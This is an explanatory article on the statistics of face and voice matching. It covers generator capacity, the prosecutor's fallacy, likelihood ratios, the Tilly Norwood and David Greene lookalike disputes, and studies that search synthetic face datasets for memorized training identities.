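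Even a better machine test would reveal little about how people judge facial similarity, because people and face-recognition systems often disagree about which strangers look alike. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports striking disagreement on this between 177 people and 10 face-recognition networks.

### How many different people can a generator draw?

Nobody has a good count of how many faces people can tell apart, but there are estimates for machines. *On the Biometric Capacity of Generative Face Models* (Boddeti, Sreekumar and Ross, 2023) estimates the "capacity" of several generators, meaning the largest number of different people each could produce before a face matcher would confuse them.

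They work with matchers whose embeddings have 512 numbers and all lie on the surface of a sphere. The faces that a generator produces occupy one large cap of the sphere, like the region around a pole on a globe. Pictures of one person occupy a much smaller cap. The capacity is how many times the small area goes into the large one:

C = area of a cap with half-angle (θ + δ) ÷ area of a cap with half-angle (φ + δ)

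Here θ is half the angle that the population of generated faces spans, φ is half the angle for one person, and δ is a margin set by the match threshold. On a circle the ratio would be (θ + δ)/(φ + δ). In 512 dimensions, area grows so quickly with angle that if the sine of one cap's half-angle is 3% larger than another's, the larger cap has a few million times the area.

Boddeti and colleagues compared every pair among 10,000 to 100,000 generated faces from each model and estimated θ as the 5th percentile of the similarity scores. Most of the generators cannot generate the same person twice on request, so they based φ on the matcher, ArcFace. They set it to 0.2125, the score at which ArcFace wrongly accepts 0.1% of pairs of different people in a standard set of photographs.

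| False match rate | Estimated capacity of StyleGAN3 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,430,000 |
| 1% | 17,960 |
| 10% | 562 |

A strict threshold counts only very similar faces as the same person, so each person takes up less of the sphere and more people fit. The abstract describes capacity as falling when the false match rate is lowered, but in its own figures capacity rises. A generator's capacity therefore depends on the threshold, and the estimate also varies with the photographs used to set φ.

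DCFace, which can draw the same person repeatedly, has an estimated capacity of only 11,900 distinct identities at a false match rate of 0.1%, because its pictures of one person vary more. The survey *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) reports 20,000 new identities for DCFace. If both figures are right, some of these supposedly different people must match one another.

These are upper limits because the calculation allows no gaps between the caps and assumes the best possible arrangement of people, whereas a generator produces faces at random. If pairs of generated faces match as often as pairs of real strangers, then at a match rate of 0.1% a random batch of 38 faces is more likely than not to contain a match.

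*On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification* (Razeghi, 2026) proposes a stricter definition. Each synthetic person must match their own pictures with at least a chosen probability, and every pair of different people must fail to match with at least a chosen probability, so a good average is not enough. If each person's pictures fill a cap, ruling out false matches completely requires the centres of any two caps to be separated by at least the threshold angle plus twice the cap's radius.

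A score of 0.2125 corresponds to an angle of about 78°. If each person's pictures lay up to 10° from that person's centre, the centres would have to be at least 98° apart. A classical geometric result shows that at most eight directions can be that far apart, even in 512 dimensions. Allowing occasional errors makes room for more people. The number of people the same matcher can tell apart can therefore range from eight to over a million, depending on what "different people" means.

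Other researchers have tried to create synthetic people who match no real person. Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Colliding Biometric Identities for Digital Entities*, fitted 10 million synthetic identities into the gaps between 360,000 real ones without an observed collision, and estimated that there was room for about 7,400 times as many. They then generated images of a million of the synthetic identities and ran them through the matcher, where 98.61% still collided with none of the real people.

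A developer can therefore keep generated faces away from known people, but 360,000 people are only about 1 in 22,000 of those alive. In Ji and colleagues' test set, real and synthetic faces matched in 0.01% of comparisons, and at that rate each synthetic face would match about 780,000 living people. They also found that valid synthetic identities have to lie among real faces. *HyperFace* (2024) similarly reports that real faces cover only part of the sphere, and that keeping synthetic identities close to that part improves the images.

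The number of people a face recognition system would confuse with a given face can be estimated from its false match rate alone. At a rate of one in a million, an average face would match about 7,800 of 7.8 billion strangers. At one in 160 million, roughly the rate implied by one leading search system's results, it would still match about 50. An ordinary generated face would therefore very likely match a real person in such a system, though an unusual one might match nobody.

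Human viewers are harder to convince than face matchers. Boddeti and colleagues used a matcher to find the most similar pairs among 50,000 faces from each of two generators, and even these pairs did not appear to show the same person. Each set contains about 1.25 billion pairs, so if faces were evenly spread, the closest pair should look about as alike as a face and its nearest neighbour among 1.25 billion people. This is weak evidence against Suchow and Gürkan, because a human might have found closer pairs than the matcher did.

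### Whose double?

Suchow and Gürkan's argument makes it plausible that many generated faces have a real double by the standards of an average viewer, but it doesn't identify the double. Suppose each generated face has 20 living doubles, the number that follows from their figures. The chance that a particular woman is one of them is then about 1 in 390 million. A company that published a million generated faces would produce around 20 million doubles in total, but would have only about a 0.26% chance of producing a double of her. It would be unsurprising if some strangers complained, but nobody could predict which ones.

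The doubles are also spread across the world, so few will be in any given training set. With 20 living doubles, the chance that at least one is among 70,000 randomly chosen people is about 1 in 5,600. An auditor who finds a generated face's double in the training set therefore cannot dismiss the match as chance merely because everyone has a double somewhere.

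## What does a match prove about where a face came from?

A match between a generated face and a training photograph is evidence that the model memorized the person in the photograph. The evidence is weaker if the match could easily have occurred without memorization. Forensic scientists have long had the same problem with blood, hair and DNA, because other people may share the traits that link a suspect to a sample from the crime scene.

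They weigh such a match by comparing two hypotheses. For a generated face, H₁ is that the model memorized the person in the photograph, and H₂ is that the resemblance is coincidental. The likelihood ratio (LR) is how many times more probable the evidence E is under H₁ than under H₂:

LR = P(E | H₁) ÷ P(E | H₂)

The vertical bar means "given". Multiplying the odds of H₁ before the match by this ratio gives the odds after it:

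posterior odds = prior odds × LR

Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, give the example of a suspect who seems 20% likely to be guilty, or odds of 1 to 4. Tests then show that the suspect has the culprit's blood type, which 10% of people share. A guilty suspect would certainly match and an innocent one would match one time in ten, so the ratio is 10. Multiplying the odds by 10 raises them to 10 to 4, a probability of 71%.

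An expert on matching can estimate the likelihood ratio, but the prior odds have to come from everything else known about the case. For a generator, the prior odds depend on the base rate, which is how common memorized outputs are overall. If the developer trained the model with differential privacy, that limits how strongly any output can support the claim that the model was trained on a particular person's data.

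### The prosecutor's fallacy

Thompson and Schumann gave the name "prosecutor's fallacy" to the mistake of subtracting the frequency of a matching trait from one and treating the result as the probability of guilt. An experienced prosecutor once insisted to one of them that he could calculate guilt this way. For a blood type that 10% of people share, he put the chance of guilt at 90%, regardless of the other evidence. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) notes that defence lawyers have used the fallacy too.

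They illustrate the mistake with an example about briefcases. Suppose all lawyers own one, and so does one person in ten overall. By the prosecutor's logic, a man with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer, because only 10% of people own one. He probably isn't, because lawyers are so few that other briefcase owners outnumber them.

In the classic court case, which predates the name, a jury convicted Malcolm and Janet Collins of a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles after witnesses described a blonde woman with a ponytail who fled in a yellow car driven by a black man with a beard and moustache. The prosecutor had a mathematics instructor explain that the probabilities of independent events multiply, then supplied his own probability for each of six characteristics and multiplied them to get 1 in 12 million.

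In *People v. Collins*, the California Supreme Court reversed Malcolm Collins's conviction, in an opinion by Sullivan (1968). The prosecutor had no evidence for any of his numbers, such as one car in ten being partly yellow. He also treated the characteristics as independent, although most men with beards also have moustaches. But Sullivan thought the method was wrong even with correct numbers, because 1 in 12 million would only be the chance that a random couple fits the description. It could not show which of the few couples who fit had committed the robbery.

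His appendix works out how likely a second such couple would be, given that the witnesses saw one. It uses the same formula as a one-to-many search. If p is the probability that a random couple fits and N is the number of couples in the area, then:

P(more than one | at least one) = [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ − N·p·(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹] ÷ [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]

With p at 1 in 12 million and N near 12 million, the result is over 40%. This is not the probability that the Collinses were innocent either. If all 12 million couples had been equally suspect beforehand, the prior odds of guilt would have been about 1 to 12 million. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio of 12 million gives even odds, before any other evidence.

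An auditor commits the prosecutor's fallacy by writing that a match has a one-in-a-million chance of arising by accident, so the model almost certainly memorized the person. The opposite mistake is to dismiss the match because, at this false match rate, about 7,800 living people would match any face. Thompson and Schumann call this the defence attorney's fallacy. In their example, a lawyer dismisses a blood type match because 10,000 people in a city of a million share that type, and forgets that hardly any of them are suspects. An auditor who dismisses a face match this way likewise forgets that hardly any of the 7,800 people are in the training set.

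Thompson and Schumann tested how the wording of a statistic affects these errors. They gave 144 students a written case about a liquor-store robbery, in which a hair in the robber's ski mask was indistinguishable from the suspect's. Half read that there was a 2% chance of such a match if the suspect was innocent, and 16 of these 72 students put the probability of guilt at exactly 98%. The other half read that 2% of people had such hair, about 20,000 in a city of a million, and only 3 of these students answered 98%. But 12 students in this group gave the match no weight, compared with 6 in the first. In this experiment and a second one, people on the whole gave the statistics less weight than Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the odds formula, would justify.

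### One flagged face

Suppose an auditor searches each generated face against a training set of 70,000 people, using a matcher with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000. Each search then has a 6.8% chance of at least one false match. Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 generated faces is memorized, and that the matcher catches 95% of those.

Out of 100,000 generated faces, 100 are memorized, and the matcher flags 95 of them. It also flags about 6,750 of the other 99,900. So 95 of about 6,850 flagged faces, or 1.4%, are memorized. A match is still evidence, since it raises the probability that a face is memorized from 0.1% to 1.4%. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.068, or about 14.

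An easy mistake is to divide 0.95 by the FMR for a single comparison, one in a million, which gives a ratio of 950,000. With prior odds of 1 to 999, that ratio would give the flagged face a 99.9% probability of being memorized.

The ratio of 950,000 is correct for the hypothesis that the model memorized one particular person, but the prior odds of 1 to 999 are for the hypothesis that it memorized anybody. If all 70,000 people are equally likely to be the memorized one, the prior for each is 1 in 70 million. Multiplying by 950,000 gives odds of about 1 to 74, or 1.3%. This is slightly below 1.4% because some searches return more than one match.

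The 70,000 people may not be equally likely to have been memorized, because models memorize duplicated photographs far more often than others. If duplication made one woman 1,000 times as likely as average to be memorized, a match with her would be about 93% likely to be genuine. A match with the same similarity score to a woman whose photograph appears once would still be about 1% likely to be genuine.

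The result depends heavily on the base rate of 1 in 1,000, which is only an assumption. The table shows the share of flagged faces that are memorized at several base rates. The last column uses the FMR implied by one leading search system and assumes the matcher still catches 95% of memorized faces.

| Memorized faces among all outputs | FMR of 1 in 1 million | FMR of 1 in 160 million |
|---|---|---|
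| 1 in 10,000 | 0.14% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4% | 69% |
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 96% |
| 1 in 10 | 61% | 99.6% |

Better face recognition therefore helps a great deal, provided its error rate is as low on generated faces as on passport photographs, but it cannot make up for an unknown base rate.

### The DNA database dispute

The same arithmetic applies when police find suspects by searching DNA databases. According to *DNA Database Searches*, the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, proposed in 1992 that investigators use such a match only as a reason for further tests on a new sample, and not tell the jury about the first match.

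A second committee's report, the National Research Council's *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996), instead recommended multiplying the probability of a random match by the number of people in the database. The statisticians David Balding and Peter Donnelly argued that same year that this correction was wrong. They reasoned that a search that finds only one match is slightly stronger evidence against that person than a test of that person alone, because it also rules out everyone else in the database.

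Suppose a million people could have left a bloodstain, all equally likely. A DNA database holds 10,000 of them, and the profile from the stain has a 1 in 10 million chance of matching a random person. A search of the database finds exactly one match.

| | Committee's approach | Balding and Donnelly's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | The source is in the database, or is not | The source is the matching person, or someone outside the database |
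| Prior odds | 1 to 99 | 1 to 990,000 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Posterior odds | 10.1 to 1 | 10.1 to 1 |

The two approaches must agree because, after the search, only one person in the database could be the source. If the police had tested only that person, the odds would have been 10 to 1, so Balding and Donnelly are right that the search slightly strengthens the case against them. It is a mistake to combine one approach's ratio with the other's prior odds. A juror who hears "10 million" and starts from the 1 to 99 odds that the source is in the database will be far too confident.

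Balding and Donnelly's case is most convincing when a database covers everybody. The person who left the blood must then be in it, so if only one person matches, that person is certainly the source. Yet the committee's ratio keeps shrinking as the database grows. The ratio still leads to the right answer when combined with the prior odds that the source is in the database, because those odds grow without limit. But a lawyer who quotes the ratio alone would make a certain identification sound weak.

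Unlike a DNA sample from a crime scene, a generated face may have no source. A search of the complete training set covers everyone the model could have memorized, but the model may have memorized nobody, which has a prior probability of 99.9% in the worked example. Ruling out the other 69,999 people therefore removes at most 0.1% of the prior probability, so Balding and Donnelly's gain from exclusion is negligible. The committee's correction fits the question an auditor would naturally ask, which is whether the model memorized anyone. It divides the likelihood ratio of 950,000 by 70,000 to give about 14, which is then multiplied by the prior odds of 1 to 999.

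The 1992 proposal is also a sensible rule for auditors. A face matcher uses only the face, so the background and clothes are evidence that played no part in the search. If a generated face matches a woman's and has the same curtain behind it as in her training photograph, the match is much harder to attribute to chance.

### Which people are the fair comparison?

The denominator of the likelihood ratio is the probability of a match if the resemblance is coincidental. An auditor can estimate it by comparing generated faces with people whose photographs the developers did not use, but who are similar in age, sex and ethnicity to the people in the training set. Random people from the whole world would match too rarely and make the ratio too high, because even a generator that has memorized nobody produces the kinds of faces it trained on.

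The choice of comparison pairs can change the result a great deal. Suppose a matcher catches 95% of memorized faces and has the false match rates that Grother reported for men from different regions. The likelihood ratio for the same match is about 1,500 if the comparison is with pairs of West African men, 23,000 with pairs of Eastern European men, and at least 950,000 with pairs of one Pole and one Ghanaian. An auditor who tests a generator of West African faces but uses the rate for Polish-Ghanaian pairs would overstate the evidence by a factor of more than 600.

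The Collins court doubted that a statistician could work out afterwards which couples or cars might have been at the scene of a street robbery. An auditor who has the training set can see from its photographs what kinds of people to compare with. If the developer keeps the training set secret, the auditor has to guess at the comparison group, much as the prosecutor did.

### From a score to a likelihood ratio

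A match is a yes-or-no result, but a face matcher produces a score, which contains more information. To use it, forensic scientists collect scores from many pairs of pictures of the same person and many pairs of different people, and fit a curve to each set. The likelihood ratio for a score s is the height of the first curve at s divided by the height of the second:

LR(s) = f(s | same person) ÷ f(s | different people)

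Suppose that same-person scores follow a bell curve centred on 0.7 and different-person scores follow one centred on 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 0.475 accepts about one in a million different-person pairs and nearly 99% of same-person pairs. A score above the threshold is therefore nearly a million times as likely for a same-person pair as for a different-person pair. But a score of exactly 0.475 is only about 6,300 times as likely, because most same-person pairs score much higher. A result that only just passes the threshold is therefore far weaker evidence than the matcher's published error rates suggest.

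A score of 0.7 would give a ratio of about 44 billion. That number depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, because nobody has compared enough pairs of strangers to check it. A cautious expert would cap the ratio at what the test data can support.

Scientists test such a method on pairs for which they know the truth. The method is well calibrated if its ratios mean what they should, so that a ratio of 1,000 turns up 1,000 times as often for same-person pairs as for different-person pairs. The usual measure, Cllr (the log-likelihood-ratio cost), penalizes a method for misleading results:

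Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-person pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-person pairs]

A perfect method scores 0, and one that always gives a ratio of 1, which provides no information, scores 1. A method that scores above 1 is worse than having none. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. The penalty for a ratio of 1,000 is almost zero if the two faces belong to the same person, but about 10 if they belong to strangers.

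Suppose a method gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to every same-person pair and to 1 in 100 different-person pairs, and 1/1,000 to the rest. The high ratio should be 100, because that result is 100 times as common among same-person pairs as among different-person pairs. Changing 1,000 to 100 lowers Cllr from 0.051 to 0.041, although the method separates the pairs no better than before.

Even after calibration, a score measures only how similar two faces are, not how common such faces are. A score of 0.5 between two ordinary-looking faces is weaker evidence than the same score between two unusual ones, because many more strangers resemble an ordinary face. A method that uses only the score averages over the two cases, so it overstates the evidence for ordinary faces and understates it for unusual ones. Experts can also reasonably disagree about the comparison group and the shape of the curves,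 so a single number looks more certain than it is.

"Same person" normally means that one person sat for both pictures, but nobody sat for a generated face. A likelihood ratio built from real photographs measures how strongly a score favours two pictures of one person over pictures of two different people. To interpret a score as evidence of memorization, a researcher would also need scores from generated faces known to be memorized and from others known not to be. Few collections of such faces exist, so a laboratory can report an excellent Cllr for ordinary photographs without having tested whether its method can detect memorization.

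### Tilly Norwood's doubles

Eline Van der Velden, a Dutch comedian and technologist, developed the AI "actress" Tilly Norwood with her production company, Particle 6. *Hollywood erupts as talent agents circle 'AI actor' Tilly Norwood* (Smith, 2025) reported that several talent agents were interested in signing the character. Because of the publicity, a very large audience saw its face. The Scottish performer Briony Monroe then wrote that people had told her "an image of my face may have been used" for one of the pictures (The New Daily, 2025).

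Monroe is referring to one picture with a medieval theme. She told STV News that the character looks different in every clip and picture. If so, chance had many opportunities to produce a resemblance to her, and she has naturally pointed to the closest one. IBTimes UK's *This TikTok Musician Could Be AI Actress Tilly Norwood's Real-Life Double* presents a second woman, the Nashville musician Stella Hennen, as the character's double. This doesn't refute Monroe, because different pictures could have different sources, but it does suggest that the character can resemble someone without copying her, unless Particle 6 copied both women. The company denies copying Monroe.

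What a match proves depends heavily on the comparison group. Suppose, for illustration, that one AI character in 1,000 copies the face of some young actress, that there are 10,000 young actresses, and that every character has 20 living lookalikes.

| Who the doubles are | Characters with an actress as a chance double | Probability that an actress who finds her double is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people spread evenly over 7.8 billion | 1 in 39,000 | about 97% |
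| 20 people among 50 million women of similar age and background | 1 in 250 | about 20% |

The second row is much more realistic, since a character designed as a young woman will not have elderly men as doubles. The result also depends on what counts as a double. If viewers would accept 2,000 women as doubles instead of 20, the 20% falls to well under 1%. These numbers aren't estimates for Monroe's case, but they show why a striking resemblance cannot settle it.

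An expert could score how closely the medieval picture resembles photographs of Monroe, Hennen and a few thousand other actresses of similar age. If Monroe's score were far above all the others, a chance resemblance would be much harder to believe. But the score would not show whether her face came from an image model's training data or from a photograph that someone uploaded. The prompts, reference images and earlier drafts would be better evidence of that, and Particle 6 probably has them.

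Records can greatly change the prior odds. STV News also describes Gayanne Potter, a voice-over artist who believes that Readspeaker, a speech-software company, made its AI voice "Iona" from her recordings. Potter had worked for Readspeaker, and the company says it has a contract with her, so her claim needs much less support from the sound of the voice than a stranger's would. The dispute is about what she agreed to.

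### David Greene's voice

David Greene hosted *Morning Edition*, a news programme on the US public radio network NPR, for nearly a decade. In January 2026 he sued Google over the male voice in NotebookLM, a tool that turns documents into podcast-style conversations. His *Complaint* (Greene, 2026) alleges that Google trained its software on his recordings. Google replied that it based the voice on a paid professional actor, according to Oremus in *He spent decades perfecting his voice. Now he says Google stole it*.

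Greene's complaint relies on an unnamed forensic software company, which reported a "confidence rating of 53-60%" that Google had used his voice to train its model. An exhibit shows that the company used four speaker-recognition models, which work much like face matchers, to compare his voice with the Google model's. They gave similarity scores of 0.53, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.61, which the company presented as percentages on a scale from −100% to 100%.

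As with faces, a similarity of 0.6 between two voices does not mean a 60% probability that they belong to the same speaker. Even if we had that probability, it would not be the probability that Google trained on Greene, because the voice could belong to an actor who sounds like him. The four scores are also not separate pieces of evidence. The models all compared the same two voices, so a chance resemblance that raises one score would probably raise the others, and multiplying their ratios would repeat the mistake in the Collins case.

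The company did compare the NotebookLM voices with other NPR hosts as a control, and the highest score was 0.35, for A Martínez. That is about as high as the similarity between Greene and Martínez, which was 0.34 for one recording, although Greene describes the similarity to other hosts as little to none. The gap between 0.35 and 0.53 counts in Greene's favour.

But the exhibit lists only about a dozen control scores, and some compare female hosts with NotebookLM's female voice. Even if a dozen independent comparisons with similar men had all scored below 0.53, more than 20% of such men could still score 0.53 or higher. The true share is probably much lower, but a dozen scores are too few to show how low it is.

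The hosts are not the best comparison group either. Greene became a suspect because listeners recognized the voice and named him, so a large audience had in effect searched its memory of famous voices. Oremus reports that online users also named the technology podcaster Leo Laporte and the hosts of the podcast *Armchair Expert*. A fairer control would count how many of several hundred male American broadcasters with a similar pitch and manner score above 0.53.

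An expert would also need to know how artificial voices usually score against the people whose recordings shaped them. If they usually score above 0.8, a score of 0.6 might even count against Greene. If they usually score around 0.6, and only one similar broadcaster in 1,000 scores that high by chance, the ratio would be about 1,000. The complaint gives no such figures.

Greene argues that the resemblance between his voice and the one in the podcasts cannot be accidental, and that his voice must have been in the training data. This assumes that the probability of a chance match is zero, which is the point in dispute. His argument about opportunity is better. Years of his broadcasts were available to a company that needed recorded speech, which raises the prior odds that it trained on them.

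Google's explanation is easier to test than coincidence in general. An expert could use the same models to score the NotebookLM voice against the actor's studio recordings and against Greene's broadcasts. If the actor scored much higher, Google's account would become far more likely. But Google could have chosen the actor because he sounds like Greene. The resemblance would then be deliberate, even without any training on Greene's voice. A likelihood ratio that compares only "trained on Greene" with "coincidence" leaves out this possibility.

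Bette Midler set a US precedent in a 1988 case, when she successfully sued the carmaker Ford over a commercial in which a hired singer imitated her. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Oremus that Greene likewise need not prove that Google trained on his voice, but would have to show that enough listeners think the voice is his. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, thinks Greene may lose if a jury decides the voice only has a typical newsreader's delivery, which the model learned from a large dataset.

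The federal court also treated the origin of the voice as separate from the central question. Google had argued that the claims were really about copying recordings and so fell under federal copyright law. In July 2026, Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026) and sent the case back to state court. He reasoned that the claims concern what NotebookLM produces, and that copying is at most how Google came to use Greene's voice. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that a California judge has since overruled Google's demurrer, an objection that a claim would fail in law even if all its facts were true. That ruling lets the case continue without deciding where the voice came from.

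## What have searches for training identities in generated faces found?

Developers of face matchers need millions of training photographs, and they have mostly scraped them from the web without asking the people shown. The creators of several large collections have since withdrawn them. In *Beyond Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025) count 25 synthetic replacements, which contain generated pictures of people who supposedly don't exist. A synthetic collection doesn't protect the people in the generator's training photographs if it reproduces their faces, so several groups have searched for such faces.

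Most of the searches follow the same steps:

1. Turn every real face and every generated face into an embedding with a face matcher.
2. Choose a threshold with a known false match rate (FMR), such as 0.1%.
3. For each generated face, find the real face with the highest similarity score.
4. Report the share of generated faces whose highest score reaches the threshold.

With S for the generated faces, R for the real ones and τ for the threshold:

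leakage = share of faces s in S for which the highest cos(s, r), over all r in R, is at least τ

Researchers have used this percentage as an estimate of how many generated faces expose a real person.

### Average scores from five matchers

An early study, *This Face Does Not Exist... But It Might Be Yours!* (Tinsley, Czajka and Flynn, 2021), tested StyleGAN2, a face generator that Nvidia trained on the 70,000 photographs in Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ). StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network, trained to tell generated pictures from real ones, will classify as real.

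The researchers paired each of 57,094 training photographs with one generated face and scored the pairs, rather than looking for each face's closest match. For comparison, they scored 28,547 pairs of training photographs that showed different people. They reasoned that if identities leaked, generated faces should on average be closer to real faces than real faces of different people are to each other.

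The five matchers that Tinsley and colleagues used gave conflicting results. With ArcFace and SphereFace, generated faces were closer to real ones. With FaceNet and the open-source package face_recognition, they were slightly further away. The commercial MegaMatcher, the most accurate of the five in a preliminary test, showed no detectable difference. The researchers had come to expect the most accurate matchers to reveal leakage, but the two that did ranked second and fourth in accuracy.

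This design could hardly have detected the memorization of particular people. Even if every generated face had been an exact copy of a training photograph, pairing faces without regard to resemblance would have put a copy next to its original only about once in the whole experiment, so the average would barely have changed. The average can change, however, if the kinds of faces differ. Tinsley and colleagues used a StyleGAN2 setting that gives up some variety for quality by keeping faces nearer the centre of the model's range. More typical faces may well score higher against everybody, including people the model never saw.

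They also calculated that, with ArcFace and a nominal FMR of 1 in 1,000, people in the training data would be 6.6 times as likely as people outside it to be falsely matched to a generated face. But the rate for people outside the data comes from pairs of FFHQ photographs, all of which Nvidia had used for training. The ratio therefore compares generated faces with real faces and does not show whether being in the training set made a difference.

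Colbois, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2021), in *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets*, compared 11,000 StyleGAN2 identities with all 70,000 FFHQ photographs and concluded that the generator was not just reproducing people from FFHQ. They mention that FFHQ contains many children, so StyleGAN2 generates many children, and face matchers trained mostly on adults are bad at telling children apart. Later searches ran into the same problem.

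### Counting whom a generator keeps drawing

Webster, Rabin and colleagues used a better control in *This Person (Probably) Exists* (2021). They carried out an "identity membership attack", an attempt to identify the people in a generator's training data from its output. This is a form of membership inference, which means testing whether a model was trained on a given record.

The researchers trained StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2, on pictures of between 30 and 880 people, with roughly 350 pictures of each. They then trained a classifier on other photographs to recognize 8,631 people, including everyone in the generator's training set. The generator produced 17,262 faces, an average of two per person the classifier could recognize, and the classifier assigned each face to the person it most resembled. The attack flagged anyone who was matched to more than 20 faces, ten times the average,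 as a likely member of the training set.

Most people on the list were not in the generator's training data, so the attack's results on them show how often it wrongly flags someone. The counts below follow from the precision and recall that Webster and colleagues report.

| People in the training set | People flagged | Flagged people who were in the training set | Success rate of random guessing |
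|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 69 | 17 (25%) | 0.3% |
| 58 | 74 | 30 (41%) | 0.7% |
| 111 | 59 | 41 (69%) | 1.3% |
| 220 | 49 | 37 (76%) | 2.5% |
| 440 | 28 | 12 (43%) | 5.1% |
| 880 | 21 | 3 (14%) | 10.2% |

The attack was about 70 times as accurate as guessing with 30 people in the training set, 30 times as accurate with 220, and only 1.4 times as accurate with 880. The share of correct flags rises at first only because guessing gets easier as more of the people on the list are in the training set.

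The strict threshold partly explains the weak result with 880 training people. Even if the generator had drawn only those people, in equal shares, it would have drawn each of them fewer than 20 times on average, so the attack would have missed about half of them. But a looser threshold of two appearances, which avoids this problem, was right only 12.5% of the time, against 10.2% for guessing. The decline therefore seems mostly real, although a better classifier might have found more.

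The number of pictures per person also mattered. In a second experiment, Webster and colleagues trained StyleGAN on 80 people with about 300 pictures each and 2,000 others with 20 each. The attack flagged 32 people, and 18 of them were among the 80, who made up less than 1% of the list. It could not distinguish the other 2,000 from people the generator had never seen.

Model size and training time also affected memorization. LSGAN, an older generator with about a tenth as many parameters as StyleGAN, leaked many identities when it was trained on 58 people. Of the people the attack flagged, 80% were in the training set, and the attack found 84% of the people in that set. With 111 people, both figures fell below 10%. StyleGAN memorized individuals in much larger training sets. Its pictures stopped improving after about 17,000 iterations, but the attack kept getting more precise, so developers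 could reduce memorization without losing quality by stopping training earlier.

These experiments are the best evidence of the group that face generators memorize people, because they compare people in the training data with people outside it. They also suggest that FFHQ, with one photograph per person, is a relatively safe training set. But as Webster and colleagues point out, memorization is much harder to rule out than to detect.

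### Inspecting the closest pairs

In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) applied the nearest-match search to six synthetic collections: DCFace, IDNet, SFace, GANDiffFace and two versions of IDiff-Face. They compared every generated picture with every photograph in the generator's training set and examined the 1,500 highest-scoring pairs for each collection.

They found leaked people in all six, counting only pairs on which several observers all agreed. In some pairs, the generated picture was a slightly altered training photograph, and in others it seemed to show the same person in a different pose or light. The top 100 pairs for DCFace included convincing ones, even though its developers had already removed pictures that scored too close to the training photographs.

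Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel also found that almost every generated face had a training photograph above their threshold, set at an FMR of 0.01%. Chance alone would produce this result, which they call surprising. At that rate, a face should match about 49 photographs of strangers among the 494,000 in CASIA-WebFace, the training set for DCFace, IDNet and SFace, and about 7 in FFHQ. Roughly 99.9% of faces would match somebody even if the generators had memorized nobody.

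Many of the top-scoring pairs showed children, in some the generated picture contained no face, and in others the two faces did not look like the same person. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel discarded all of these and concluded that they could not yet extract a reliable statistic for leakage from the scores.

Inspecting the most similar pairs can show that a generator has leaked someone's identity, but not how often this happens. DCFace's half a million pictures and the 494,000 photographs in CASIA-WebFace make about 247 billion pairs, and the researchers looked at the 1,500 most similar, or about one in 165 million. Such an extreme selection would include remarkable lookalikes even if the generator had memorized nobody. Chance is not a serious explanation when a generated picture repeats the details of a particular photograph. When only the face is similar, the evidence depends on the observers'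 judgment, and people are poor at telling unfamiliar lookalikes apart. A blind control would have helped, in which the same observers judged the closest pairs between generated pictures and photographs that the generator had never used.

In *HyperFace*, the same two researchers ran this search on their own synthetic collection. The closest matches in FFHQ were again children. Some of the remaining pairs looked alike, but the researchers found it difficult to conclude that any identity had leaked. They also deleted the generated pictures in the 200 closest pairs and trained a new face matcher on the rest. It was about as accurate as the one trained on the full collection, so a developer who is unsure about the closest matches can remove them.

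In *SynthProv*, Singh, Bhatia and colleagues (2024) combined face-matcher scores with distances in StyleGAN2's latent space, the internal space of numbers from which it generates each picture, to identify the training photographs that leak most, which they call "leaking reals". This requires access to the generator, which outside auditors often lack. A high rank is also weak evidence on its own, since some photograph would rank first even if nothing had leaked.

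### Matches that could not be leaks

The 2025 survey by Borsukiewicz and colleagues contained early signs of a problem with the nearest-match search. They looked for the closest CASIA-WebFace photograph to each picture in the publicly available synthetic collections. One collection, DigiFace-1M, also had a small number of very close matches, though Microsoft had rendered it with computer graphics from head scans of 511 consenting people, so it had no generator that could have memorized CASIA-WebFace. The closest of these matches involved malformed pictures.

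One CASIA-WebFace photograph of a person wearing a face mask was among the closest matches for seven synthetic collections. The seven are unlikely to have all leaked the same person. The mask probably hid most of the face, causing the matcher to give the photograph high scores against many others.

GANDiffFace also had many close matches in CASIA-WebFace. The survey describes GANDiffFace as built only on FFHQ and attributes the matches to people who appear in both datasets. But according to Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, GANDiffFace also used a version of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on billions of pictures from the web. CASIA-WebFace consists of pictures from the film database IMDb, so Stable Diffusion was probably trained on pictures of many of the same actors. Some of the matches may therefore be people Stable Diffusion memorized.

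Developers also disagree about whether the same pictures show new people. Vec2Face's developers reported that only 0.4% of its generated pictures overlapped with real people, and they removed those pictures. The developers of VIGFace, a rival collection, claimed that Vec2Face fails to create new identities.

### Phantom leakage

In 2026, Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested the search method itself by running it on nine synthetic collections against four real ones, using five face matchers and a false match rate of 0.1%. Many of the pairings were negative controls, in which the real collection was not used to train or steer the generator, so a sound test should find little leakage in them. The table shows some of the results for three of the matchers.

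| Synthetic collection | Real collection | Used to make it? | IResNet18 | TransFace | EdgeFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SynFace | WebFace4M | No | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SynFace | FFHQ | Yes | 9.1% | 98.7% | 100% |
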